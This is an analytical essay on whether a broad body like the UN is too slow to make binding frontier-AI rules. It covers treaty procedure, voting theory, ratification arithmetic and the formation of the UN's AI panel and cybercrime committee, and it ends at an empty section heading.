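# Membership and speed in international AI rule-making: why a body of over a hundred states may be too slow, and what could be built instead

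## What would a binding international AI rule be, and who wants to make one?

International AI governance is the collection of treaties, organisations and voluntary commitments through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Much of the recent argument is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which are built by a few companies in a few countries. Almost everything governments have agreed about these models is voluntary. A growing number of politicians and scientists want binding rules, and many of them assume these should be written at the United Nations, which has 193 member states, or in another body open to every country.

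Critics doubt that an organisation with over a hundred members could work fast enough. The strongest version of their argument is that such a body decides slowly because it has to hear more positions, reconcile more interests and wait for more governments than a small group does. AI systems change faster than it can decide, so by the time a rule became binding, the models it was written for would no longer be the ones that matter. The rule would then be useless, or even harmful, because governments would have put off acting while they waited for it and companies would have to meet requirements written for obsolete systems.

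Whether a body is too slow depends on how long it takes to turn a proposal into a binding rule and how long the rule's wording continues to fit the technology. Membership is the problem only if the wording would be out of date by the time a broad body adopted it, but not by the time a smaller one did. If six states would also take too long, the problem is with treaties in general, and cutting the membership solves little. The premise that a late rule will be out of date is also open to doubt. A numerical threshold or a named test can become outdated within months, whereas a simple duty to test a model before selling it may hardly age at all.

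### How states bind themselves

A binding rule is one that states have a legal duty to follow, and they usually create it by treaty. An invented example, the testing rule, would require each state that joins to stop companies on its territory from releasing an AI model above a stated level of capability until an independent evaluator has tested it for dangerous abilities. That level might be the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help, as measured on an agreed set of tests.

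The process begins with a mandate, the decision that authorises a negotiation and sets its subject, powers and deadline. For example, the UN General Assembly might pass a resolution setting up a committee to negotiate rules on testing AI models. Governments would first have to agree on whether the committee could discuss military models, and whether the testing rule would stand alone or come with money and computing power for poorer countries. A narrow mandate leaves less to argue over but gives states that build no frontier models less reason to take part.

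Delegates draft the text during the negotiation, often with help from working groups that study a question or prepare wording for the full membership. One group might define the level of capability while another decides who counts as an independent evaluator and how much access that evaluator gets. The word "release" would also be hard to define. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that a model's abilities can grow after release, when outside developers train it further on their own data. A single test before release would miss that growth, so the drafters would have to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one.

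Adoption fixes the wording. Under consensus, a text passes only if no member formally objects, so a single state that hosts a leading company could hold up the testing rule until the others accepted a higher threshold. A qualified majority requires more than half of the votes but not all of them, often two-thirds. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the default rules for treaties, requires two-thirds of the states present and voting at an international conference, unless the same majority chooses another rule. If all 193 UN members voted, 129 votes would carry the testing rule over 64 objections. Voting speeds up agreement on a text, but those 64 states could still decline to join.

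A government that then signs the treaty declares that it intends to join and, under the Vienna Convention, must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It normally does not have to make its companies test anything until it ratifies the treaty, the domestic step by which it accepts the treaty as binding. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent to ratification, and Congress would probably also have to pass a statute before the testing rule bound any company. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify. States can agree that signature alone binds them, but a rule that requires new domestic law usually has to go through a legislature anyway.

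Entry into force is the date on which the treaty starts to bind its parties, usually after a set number of ratifications. Governments ratify in parallel, so the date depends only on when the last required ratification arrives. If the testing rule required ratification by 50 of 193 states, the 143 slowest would not delay it. But the rule would bind only the states that had ratified it, and if neither the United States nor China were among them, it would not cover most frontier developers. Negotiators can guard against this by making entry into force depend on ratification by named states, but this gives each of those states a veto.

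Suppose that two years later, cheap and ordinary models exceed the threshold, while the dangerous ones have abilities that the agreed tests do not measure. The parties would have to negotiate an amendment and then ratify it. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so companies in different countries would face different thresholds for some time.

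Soft law, meaning written commitments such as principles and codes of conduct that carry no legal obligation, avoids most of these steps. A government can usually accept such commitments without asking its parliament. In February 2026, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi ended with a declaration from 86 countries, including the United States and China. According to *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*, an AFP report in The Daily Tribune, the signatories made no concrete commitment to regulate the technology and pointed instead to several voluntary initiatives. Critics found the text too generic to protect the public. If the testing rule had been in that declaration, a government that ignored it would have broken no law. Still, 86 governments agreed on the declaration, so a large number of participants does not by itself prevent agreement on a non-binding text.

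### Who is asking for rules

In September 2025 a group of public figures published an open letter demanding an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI. Among those who signed were Mary Robinson, once president of Ireland, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founders of OpenAI. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* was pessimistic about the letter's chances because the United States and China seemed unlikely to slow down to put such limits into effect.

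A year later, serving heads of government proposed something much closer to the testing rule. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September by the office of the President of Finland, 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They also urged UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. The leaders addressed the demand for testing to companies and did not specify whose law would make it mandatory. Their statement is soft law, and neither the American nor the Chinese leader was among the names published with it. By 20 November, 32 states backed it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as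 risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

France has gathered signatures for a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Security. In a video message in November, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that companies should have to agree to its principles to gain access to markets (UN News, via allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Such a condition would give a voluntary text some force without a treaty, if the governments imposing it controlled markets the companies needed.

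### The Bridgetown call

Macron was speaking at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and the government of Barbados held on 23 November 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made the most prominent recent appeal for a worldwide arrangement at the same summit. He urged states to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management, backed by independent and credible oversight" within the next year, according to AFP's report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the close of the summit he made a more modest request, asking member states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, according to the UN News account that allAfrica carried.

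Guterres said the framework should contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not put all this into practice alone. This covers much of the substance of the testing rule but deliberately leaves out the legal duty. Three days before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told reporters, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Global Issues reports that he described the framework as something countries could use to build up their own national arrangements for AI safety.

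The summit ended without a negotiated outcome, as its organisers had planned. It issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the document urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control.

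Most questions about how to draft the testing rule therefore remain open. Guterres called for credible oversight, but states have not decided who would exercise it, whether the overseer could demand access to a company's model, or what would happen to a company that released a model untested. Nor have they chosen a forum or a voting rule. There is not yet a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because a Secretary-General can propose a negotiation but only states can authorise one. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so almost all of the one-year period will fall under his successor, whom member states had not yet selected when he spoke in Bridgetown.

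The AFP report in The Express Tribune described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. It also noted that American technology executives had agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety at a meeting with President Donald Trump in September. Guterres does want binding law on one subject outside the proposed framework: he has asked states to ban lethal autonomous weapons, machines that select and kill people without human control. He repeated that call in Bridgetown, although the plan for the discussions there excluded military uses of AI.

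### A handful of countries or all 193

Guterres's case for including everyone rests partly on consent. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he told the New Delhi meeting that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries". In Bridgetown he argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. He said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first dialogue on AI governance, in July, had never taken part in a discussion of the subject before. Mottley spoke for states that buy AI but do not build it. She wanted governments like hers to be able to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and to make that power a condition of the sale.

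Guterres also makes a practical argument that bears more directly on the testing rule. He told delegates in Geneva that when countries agree on how to test systems and measure risk, "safety travels with the technology" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). On this view, incompatible national rules raise costs and protect nobody. This is a good argument for common test methods but a weaker one for having 193 states write them, since a small group could draft a method that the rest later adopted.

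The opposing view has had advocates at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, responded to a leaked draft from a panel of experts that Guterres had appointed to advise on AI. The panel proposed a policy forum of member states, an exchange to evaluate technical standards, a global fund and an AI office within the UN Secretariat. Kerry thought a facilitating office might make sense but called the involvement of 193 nations in many of these functions "a poor prescription for agility and flexibility". The panel had complained that only seven countries, the members of the G7 group of rich democracies, were parties to all seven of the major AI instruments outside the UN, while 118 were parties to none. Kerry did not find this ominous, arguing that the G7 countries had the most pressing need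 to act because AI had advanced furthest there, and that in smaller, like-minded groups they had moved faster and achieved more concrete results than the full UN membership could have.

Kerry and colleagues widened the argument in 2025, judging it premature to consolidate AI governance in one institution. They preferred a network of overlapping forums, in which some efforts would fail and others would carry on. They compared this to the internet, which has no central governing body, but conceded that AI raises much broader policy questions than the technical running of a network. Kerry found the UN's development mission compelling and wanted the organisation to concentrate on expanding access to AI and the capacity to use it, so neither text is a case for ignoring poorer countries.

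Kerry's evidence on speed comes largely from soft law. The leading example is a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 produced through its Hiroshima Process and a group of 53 nations later endorsed. Kerry's survey shows that broad bodies have adopted voluntary texts too. All UN member states took part in adopting the recommendations on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and the General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI within a few months of each other in 2024. The binding instruments in the survey are a European Union law and a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members. Both bodies have far fewer members than the UN's 193 but many more than the G7. The comparison makes it plausible that small groups write more specific texts, but it gives much less support to the idea that they would bring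 something like the testing rule into force sooner.

The two camps hardly differ on the pace of the technology. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two. That figure measures adoption, not the improvement in models that puts a capability threshold out of date. But Guterres also warned that institutions built to govern machines that follow commands are not ready for machines that decide. He concludes that states should reform the UN, while the Brookings paper concludes that they should work around it for most purposes other than development.

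Kerry objects both to the number of UN members and to how widely their interests differ, but a large group's interests don't necessarily differ more than a small group's. Five states, two of them home to the leading AI companies, could argue for years over where to set the threshold in the testing rule, while a hundred states that only import the models might agree on it quickly.

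## Why does adding members slow a decision?

Most of the theory of group decisions deals with voters and legislatures, but much of it also applies to states negotiating a treaty. It supports critics of broad bodies on one point, that a group needing every member's consent finds it harder to decide as it grows. Under other voting rules, size matters much less, and larger groups sometimes decide more easily.

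### The cost of asking for everyone's consent

In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. They distinguished two costs that each member faces. External costs are the losses a member expects from other people's actions, including group decisions it opposes. Decision-making costs are the time and effort a member spends reaching agreement.

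External costs fall as more members have to agree. If any one member could commit the whole group, every member would have to expect many unwelcome decisions, but under unanimity each member could block them. Decision-making costs rise as more members have to agree, and they rise steeply near unanimity. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* adds these costs together. If K of N members must agree, a rational member prefers the K that makes C(K) + D(K) smallest, where C(K) is the external costs and D(K) is the decision-making costs. The theory does not favour a simple majority. The best K depends on the stakes, and members who could lose something valuable will want a higher K.

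This helps explain why states disagree about voting. Under the testing rule, a government that hosts no frontier developers would lose little if a two-thirds majority set the threshold too low, but the vote could delay leading firms in the United States or China. The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* contains a similar case. An owner with more modern drilling equipment than most competitors might welcome a collective limit on drilling, but can rule out a harmful quota only if the decision requires every owner's consent.

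The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise near unanimity because no member can be replaced. If a majority is enough and one member asks too much for its vote, the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity, all the others need that member's vote, so it may hold out for most of the benefit. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, gives the example of towns where a change to the permitted use of a property fails if 20 per cent of the neighbouring owners protest. Persuading 80 per cent of the owners is much easier than persuading all of them, since a stubborn owner who rejects a reasonable offer may not find enough others to join the protest.

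The same chapter distinguishes between making a group larger and making its rule stricter. Either change makes a decision harder to reach. A simple majority takes 51 people in a group of 100 and 501 in a group of 1,000, and the second majority is harder to assemble. But a closed group of 51 that must agree unanimously will find it harder to decide than a group of 100 in which any 51 can carry the decision, because the larger group has 49 possible substitutes for anyone who refuses. A club of states that decides by consensus could therefore be slower than a much broader body that votes.

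Buchanan and Tullock also propose that a group should include another jurisdiction as long as the harm that would spill over from leaving it out outweighs the extra time and effort needed to reach decisions with it. For the testing rule, this is a strong argument for including any state that hosts a frontier developer, however hard its government is to negotiate with, and a weaker one for including a state that only imports models, at least while the sole aim is to prevent dangerous releases.

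The theory fits treaties imperfectly. Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choose a voting rule without knowing whether they will later be on the winning or losing side, but Washington and Beijing know whose companies the testing rule would restrict. The theory also assumes that members cannot easily leave, whereas an outvoted government can refuse to ratify. Refusing protects it from most external costs but leaves a gap in the treaty's coverage. Even within the theory, according to *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026), several different majorities may be equally good, and the best arrangement may be unanimity or purely private choice, which for states would mean that each government regulated alone.

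### Veto players

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) focuses on how many members can block a change rather than how many members there are. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. If the UN negotiated the testing rule by consensus, all 193 members would be veto players. Under a two-thirds rule, no single state would be one, and the assembly would count as one collective veto player.

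Adding a veto player never widens the range of changes that everyone accepts, but it doesn't always narrow it. Suppose strictness runs from 0, meaning no testing rule, to 100, meaning a rule that covers almost every new model, and each government prefers whichever option is closer to its own position. A government at 20 would accept any rule below 40, because 40 is as far from its position as no rule at all. If one veto player is at 20 and another at 80, they can agree on any rule below 40. Adding 98 governments with positions between 20 and 80 changes nothing, because they would all prefer such a rule to none. In Tsebelis's term, the first two "absorb" the newcomers. But adding one government at 5 would lower the limit from 40 to 10.

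Size still matters under consensus, because any new member might be the one at 5. If each government's position is random and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the least willing of 7 stands on average at 12.5, and the least willing of 100 at about 1. Under a two-thirds rule, the least willing government can't block a decision alone. The government whose vote completes the majority stands on average at 37.5 in a group of 7 and at about 34 in a group of 100, so enlarging the group hardly affects how strict a rule it can pass.

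For years, governments in the European Union's predecessor had made unanimity the norm in the Council of Ministers, where they decided on European laws. The Single European Act, in force from 1987, brought in qualified majority voting. Tsebelis reports that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and that the single market was complete within five years. Membership had grown from ten to twelve in 1986, so the faster pace did not come from shrinking the group. But the governments had also just committed themselves to the single market, so the voting rule probably wasn't the only cause.

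### Consensus in numbers

A simple calculation shows why consensus looks unpromising in a large body. If each state independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all *n* states accept it is 0.99 to the power *n*. This falls from 0.93 for a group of seven, the size of the G7, to 0.14 for all 193 members of the UN.

| Members | Chance that all accept, at 99% each | Chance that two-thirds accept, at 75% each | Pairs of states | Time for three-minute statements |
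|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 21 | 21 minutes |
| 29 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 406 | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 4,950 | 5 hours |
| 193 | 0.14 | over 0.99 | 18,528 | 9 hours 39 minutes |

Under a two-thirds rule, a text that each state is 99 per cent likely to accept would pass almost every time, whatever the size of the group. If each state is only 75 per cent likely to accept a more contentious text, seven states reach consensus about 13 per cent of the time and a hundred practically never do. Yet the chance of a two-thirds majority rises with membership, from 76 per cent for 7 states to 97 per cent for 100. In a large group the share of votes in favour tends to be close to 75 per cent, which is above the two-thirds required, while in a group of seven three refusals are enough to defeat the text. The effect reverses for a less popular text. If each state is 60 per cent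 likely to accept, the chance of a two-thirds majority falls from 42 per cent for 7 states to 9 per cent for 100. A larger membership makes the result of a vote more predictable, and whether that helps a text pass depends on how much support it has.

The consensus figures are too low because states often coordinate their votes in blocs rather than deciding independently. If the 193 UN members acted as ten blocs, each 99 per cent likely to accept, the chance of consensus would be 90 per cent instead of 14 per cent. But if each bloc were only 75 per cent likely to accept, the chance would be about 6 per cent.

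The calculation also assumes that the text never changes, but negotiators rewrite it to win over the last objectors. They might exempt military models from the testing rule or give a reluctant government five extra years to comply. These changes raise the chance of agreement well above 0.14, but they take time to negotiate and usually weaken the rule.

Under consensus, a delegation that stays silent counts as agreeing. It may have no instructions, be out of the room, or dislike a clause but prefer not to be the one that blocks the text. Tsebelis points out that when a rule instead requires an absolute majority of all members, absence works like a vote against. If a third of the members are away, a proposal needs three-quarters of those present, and if half are away it needs all of them. The Vienna Convention's default for treaty conferences avoids this problem by counting only states that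 are present and voting.

Larger groups also need more discussion because they contain more pairs of states that may disagree. A group of *n* states has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 7 members to 193 multiplies the membership by about 28 and the number of pairs by about 882. Negotiation among 193 states is still possible because many pairs have nothing to settle and states can negotiate in blocs. Ten blocs form only 45 pairs.

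Speaking time grows more slowly, in direct proportion to membership. At three minutes each, a hundred states need five hours for one round of statements. Ten rounds would take 50 hours, or just over eight six-hour days of meetings, compared with three and a half hours for seven states. That is a real burden, but speeches alone cannot explain a delay of several years.

### Waiting for ratification

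How soon a treaty enters into force depends more on the number of ratifications it requires than on the number of members. Suppose each of 100 states takes an exponentially distributed time to ratify, with a mean of three years. A state that has not yet ratified then has the same chance of doing so in the coming month, however long it has waited.

The first of the 100 states ratifies after an average of 3/100 of a year, the second 3/99 of a year later, the third 3/98 of a year after that, and so on. Each wait is longer than the one before because fewer states remain, and the last state alone takes another three years on average. These waits add up to about 2.1 years for the 50th ratification, 6.8 for the 90th and 15.6 for the 100th. The second half of the membership therefore takes more than six times as long as the first.

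A treaty that needs only 50 ratifications can enter into force sooner if more states take part, because more governments could be among the first 50. On these assumptions, the 50th ratification would arrive after about 0.9 years with 193 states, compared with about 2.1 years with 100. If the treaty instead required half of its members to ratify, the wait would be about 2.1 years for either number of states. A club of seven that required every member to ratify would wait 7.8 years.

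Naming essential states adds delay. If the testing rule also required ratification by both the United States and China, and each took three years on average like the other states, the expected wait would be at least 4.5 years, and these two states would cause more delay than the other 98. A low general threshold with a short list of essential states limits the delay to waiting for governments whose absence would defeat the treaty's purpose.

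Real governments are less uniform than this. Some never ratify, and a treaty that needs every state to ratify then never enters into force. The governments with the most to lose may also be the slowest, and for the testing rule they would probably include the hosts of frontier developers. The figures are useful for comparing thresholds, but they don't predict how long any particular treaty will take.

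### How large groups manage to decide

Miles Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, replied to theorists who thought that cooperation becomes much harder as groups grow. One of them, the economist Mancur Olson, argued that larger groups fall further short of providing the right amount of a collective good. His concern was free riding, where each member hopes the others will contribute instead, and this can happen even in a body that decides quickly. Kahler answered that large groups can still reach decisions if a leading core does much of the early work, members combine into blocs and the full membership delegates some tasks to a few people.

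The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war treaty on lowering trade barriers, grew out of negotiations between pairs and small groups of major trading powers, which then extended the results to others (Tirkey 2021, *Minilateralism*). Kahler called this kind of cooperation among great powers "minilateralism". GATT began with 23 countries and completed five rounds of talks in its first twenty years (Falkner 2015, *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*). By April 2015 its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), had 161 members. A broad body can contain a leading core like this, so states don't always have to choose between a small group and a universal one. But later members have less say over rules whose main terms the core has already settled.

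Kahler also drew on the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that began in 1986, in which rich and developing countries that exported farm products formed the Cairns Group. A coalition like this reduces the number of separate positions negotiators have to reconcile. Scholars disagreed about how much influence such groups had, and Kahler cites Gilbert Winham, a specialist in trade negotiations, for the view that the great powers still dominated the bargaining.

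Delegation was important at the UN conference on the law of the sea, another of Kahler's cases. More than 150 states took part, and in 1975 they asked the chairs of the main committees to prepare a single text. Delegates could then propose changes to one draft instead of comparing dozens of national proposals. But the conference ran from 1973 to 1982, so it is better evidence that large groups can agree than that they can agree quickly. Executive councils make delegation permanent, as does tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds members unless enough of them object.

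More recently, Kahler has given more weight to the problems of size. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, lists "multilateralism with large numbers" among the long-standing weaknesses of international institutions. He attributes to reliance on consensus such delays and deadlock as the failure of the Doha Round of WTO talks and the lengthy negotiations over a treaty on preparing for pandemics. Many governments still insist on large forums because they do not want a few powerful states to make the important decisions. Kahler's diagnosis suggests changing the voting rule before cutting the membership, but the states with the most to lose from a vote have the strongest reasons to keep consensus.

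### Membership and disagreement

Adding members increases speaking time, even when states agree, and the number of ratifications a treaty needs if every member must join. Bargaining time depends much more on how far apart those with a veto are than on the number of members. If states decide independently, two that are each 50 per cent likely to accept a text have a 25 per cent chance of consensus, while a hundred that are each 99 per cent likely to accept it have a 37 per cent chance.

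Small groups have some advantages in bargaining. Falkner notes that they have fewer interests to reconcile and fewer side deals to make, and that negotiators who meet in private have less reason to posture. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, two weeks of talks among the full membership failed to produce a treaty. A small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then agreed on a short political statement, the Copenhagen Accord.

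Falkner argues that they succeeded because they avoided the hardest question, how to divide the burden of cutting emissions among the main emitters. A few governments could reach a similar agreement on AI by endorsing tests before release without setting a capability threshold. They would still have to agree on that threshold before the testing rule could bind any company.

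## What happens before a working group starts work?

Before governments can bargain over the threshold in the testing rule, they have to set up the group that will draft the rule. This formation stage produces no rules, so critics of broad bodies count it as lost time. The UN's two AI bodies are the most recent example. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research for governments, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every member state. The panel first met more than 17 months after states had agreed to create it. Neither body can make a binding rule, so a committee to negotiate the testing rule would still need its own mandate and formation stage.

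### The steps and their order

A mandate provides for a group but often leaves open how it will work. At the UN, the president of the General Assembly usually asks two ambassadors, called facilitators, to consult other governments and draft a resolution. The resolution contains the group's terms of reference, which set its tasks, size and deadlines. It may also contain rules of procedure, which determine how the group takes decisions and who can attend. For the testing rule, the terms of reference might call for a treaty text within two years, and the rules of procedure would determine whether the United States or China could block that text.

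States then share out the posts among the UN's five regional groups: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and others. If the members are to be independent experts rather than government delegates, someone has to invite nominations, check for conflicts of interest and choose between the candidates. The members usually elect a chair and approve an agenda and timetable at a short organisational session. The group also needs staff, interpreters and money for travel.

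Some of these steps have to happen in order. Facilitators can't start without a mandate, nobody can fill the seats until states have agreed how many there are and who qualifies, and the members can't elect a chair until they have been chosen. But a secretariat can recruit staff, raise money and prepare background papers while states are still negotiating. It can also invite provisional nominations, although it may have to invite nominations again if states change the criteria.

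### The UN's AI panel and dialogue

Both bodies got their mandate from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted on 22 September 2024. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the expert group that Guterres convened in 2023, whose leaked draft Kerry criticised, had already proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue in its final report. The Compact committed states to creating them but did not specify the panel's size, how its members would be appointed or its relationship with governments.

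In November the president of the General Assembly named the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain as facilitators. The two ambassadors then invited member states to make general statements at a three-hour consultation on 17 January 2025 (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2024). At three minutes per statement, 60 of the 193 members would have time to speak. *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2025) confirms that the meeting took place as planned.

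The facilitators published a first draft on 19 March. It proposed a 20-person expert committee appointed by the Secretary-General and a 40-person advisory committee elected by the General Assembly, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. States eventually replaced this structure with a single panel of 40.

Much of the disagreement was about who would control the experts. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run and a larger part in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies. They also wanted to limit the role of UN agencies, which compete with each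 other for responsibilities and donor money.

In July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated a fourth revised draft under a silence procedure, which treats a text as agreed if no state objects by a deadline, in this case 18 July. The Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus on 26 August, 39 days after that deadline.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required Secretary-General Guterres to hold an open call for candidates and recommend 40 of them to the Assembly. He had to consider expertise, geography and gender, and could choose no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October and drew more than 2,600 applications, about 65 for each place. Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes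 Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and the Assembly appointed everyone on it eight days later.

The table gives the time between the dated steps, counting 30.4 days as a month.

| Step | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the facilitators | 22 September to 8 November 2024 | 1.5 |
| Preparing the first consultation | 8 November 2024 to 17 January 2025 | 2.3 |
| Writing a first draft | 17 January to 19 March 2025 | 2.0 |
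| Negotiating the resolution | 19 March to 26 August 2025 | 5.3 |
| Preparing the call for candidates | 26 August to 25 September 2025 | 1.0 |
| Receiving applications | 25 September to 31 October 2025 | 1.2 |
| Choosing 40 candidates | 31 October 2025 to 4 February 2026 | 3.2 |
| Appointing them | 4 to 12 February 2026 | 0.3 |
| Convening the first meeting | 12 February to 3 March 2026 | 0.6 |
| Writing the preliminary report | 3 March to 1 July 2026 | 3.9 |
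| **Total** | **22 September 2024 to 1 July 2026** | **21.3** |

Forming the group therefore took about four-fifths of the time between the mandate and the first report. States spent 11 months agreeing on the resolution, and finding and appointing the experts took more than five months after that. Some of these steps could have overlapped. The UN could have opened the call for candidates 70 days earlier, when the facilitators circulated their fourth draft. The Secretary-General would still have had to wait for the resolution before recommending anyone, and a late change to the criteria could have made some applications useless.

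The appointment went quickly because the Assembly could vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and requested a recorded vote. The Assembly voted 117 to two in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine objected to the expert nominated by Russia, citing a possible conflict of interest. If the appointments had required consensus, either opposing state could have blocked all 40.

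At its first meeting, on 3 March, the panel elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The resolution required one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the members that they still had to establish working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment within a few months. Oweke explains that governments had failed to agree on detailed principles for the panel and had adopted a vague resolution instead. This saved the Assembly some time by leaving the experts to write their own rules of procedure.

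The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) then met in person for three days, held more than 60 meetings online, and published a preliminary report in July, less than four months after it first met. Oweke notes that the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years for each round of assessments and its biodiversity panel about three. Governments review those panels' drafts and approve the summaries, whereas the AI panel reports without their approval. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, expects the next annual report to inform the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, about 32 months after the Compact.

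The Dialogue had a ceremonial launch in September 2025, a month after the founding resolution, but did not hold its first working meeting until 6 and 7 July 2026. The Assembly had decided to hold it alongside an existing AI summit in Geneva, which reduced the work of organising it but tied it to that summit's calendar. Delegations from 163 countries attended, as reported by Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

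None of this created a legal duty for any company or government. The panel reviews existing research and may not prescribe policy. The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and ends with a summary by its co-chairs. Both must exclude military uses of AI. If states wanted the panel to define the capability threshold in the testing rule, they would have to expand its mandate.

Oweke told Stokel-Walker that states can review both bodies, and perhaps give them "more teeth", only in 2027 or 2028. The founding resolution schedules the decision for the Assembly's 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 into 2028. Oweke added that any member state can propose a new resolution on AI at any time. States that want to negotiate the testing rule could therefore seek a separate mandate without waiting for the review.

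### The cybercrime committee

The committee that drafted the UN's cybercrime convention is a closer comparison for the testing rule because it had to write a binding treaty. The General Assembly created the committee in December 2019, after Russia proposed the treaty. The first negotiating session opened about 26 months later, on 28 February 2022.

The pandemic caused part of the delay. Records from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the committee's secretariat, show that the organisational session moved from August 2020 to May 2021. A notice reproduced by namib.online (2022) shows that COVID-19 also forced the committee to abandon a first session planned for 17 January 2022, which added another six weeks. Without these postponements, the formation stage would have lasted about 16 months, close to the AI panel's 17.

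States argued about procedure for much of the extra time. By July 2020, the United States, the European Union and others had submitted a paper in favour of consensus, which is among the UNODC documents for the organisational session. Russia wanted the committee to meet in New York and decide by simple majority. Western and Latin American states wanted it to meet in Vienna, where earlier UN talks on cybercrime had worked by consensus. Some of these states argued that countries outvoted on the text would not join the treaty.

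Walker describes the three-day session in May 2021 for the Global Initiative, which researches organised crime. Delegates appointed the committee's 15 officers, three for each regional group, but agreed on little else. The chair was from Algeria, and the vice-chairs were from countries including China, Russia and the United States. A compromise text arrived with about an hour left, and the meeting ended when the microphones cut off.

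Russia then took the text to the General Assembly, which voted on 26 May. According to the UN General Assembly record, one supporter of the text argued that after months of discussion, more work would only take states further from a compromise. Brazil proposed an amendment requiring a two-thirds majority for decisions on substance, which passed by 88 votes to 42. Under the adopted resolution, the committee could vote only after the chair had informed it that every effort to reach consensus had been exhausted.

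Those 88 votes were just over two-thirds of the votes cast for or against the amendment. The committee's original mandate had needed only a simple majority. It passed by 79 to 60, or 57 per cent, and would have failed under the rule that the committee later had to follow. But a simple majority could not settle what majority would be needed to complete the process.

The Assembly also had to decide where the committee would meet. Caribbean countries asked for more sessions in New York because they lacked representation in Vienna, and states agreed to hold three in each city. The location may matter more to small states than to large ones, because a small state without a Vienna mission could miss part of the negotiation.

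The committee agreed on a text in August 2024, almost two and a half years after its first session. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024, according to UNODC (2024). About 43 per cent of the five years between mandate and adoption passed before the first negotiating session.

### The plastics talks

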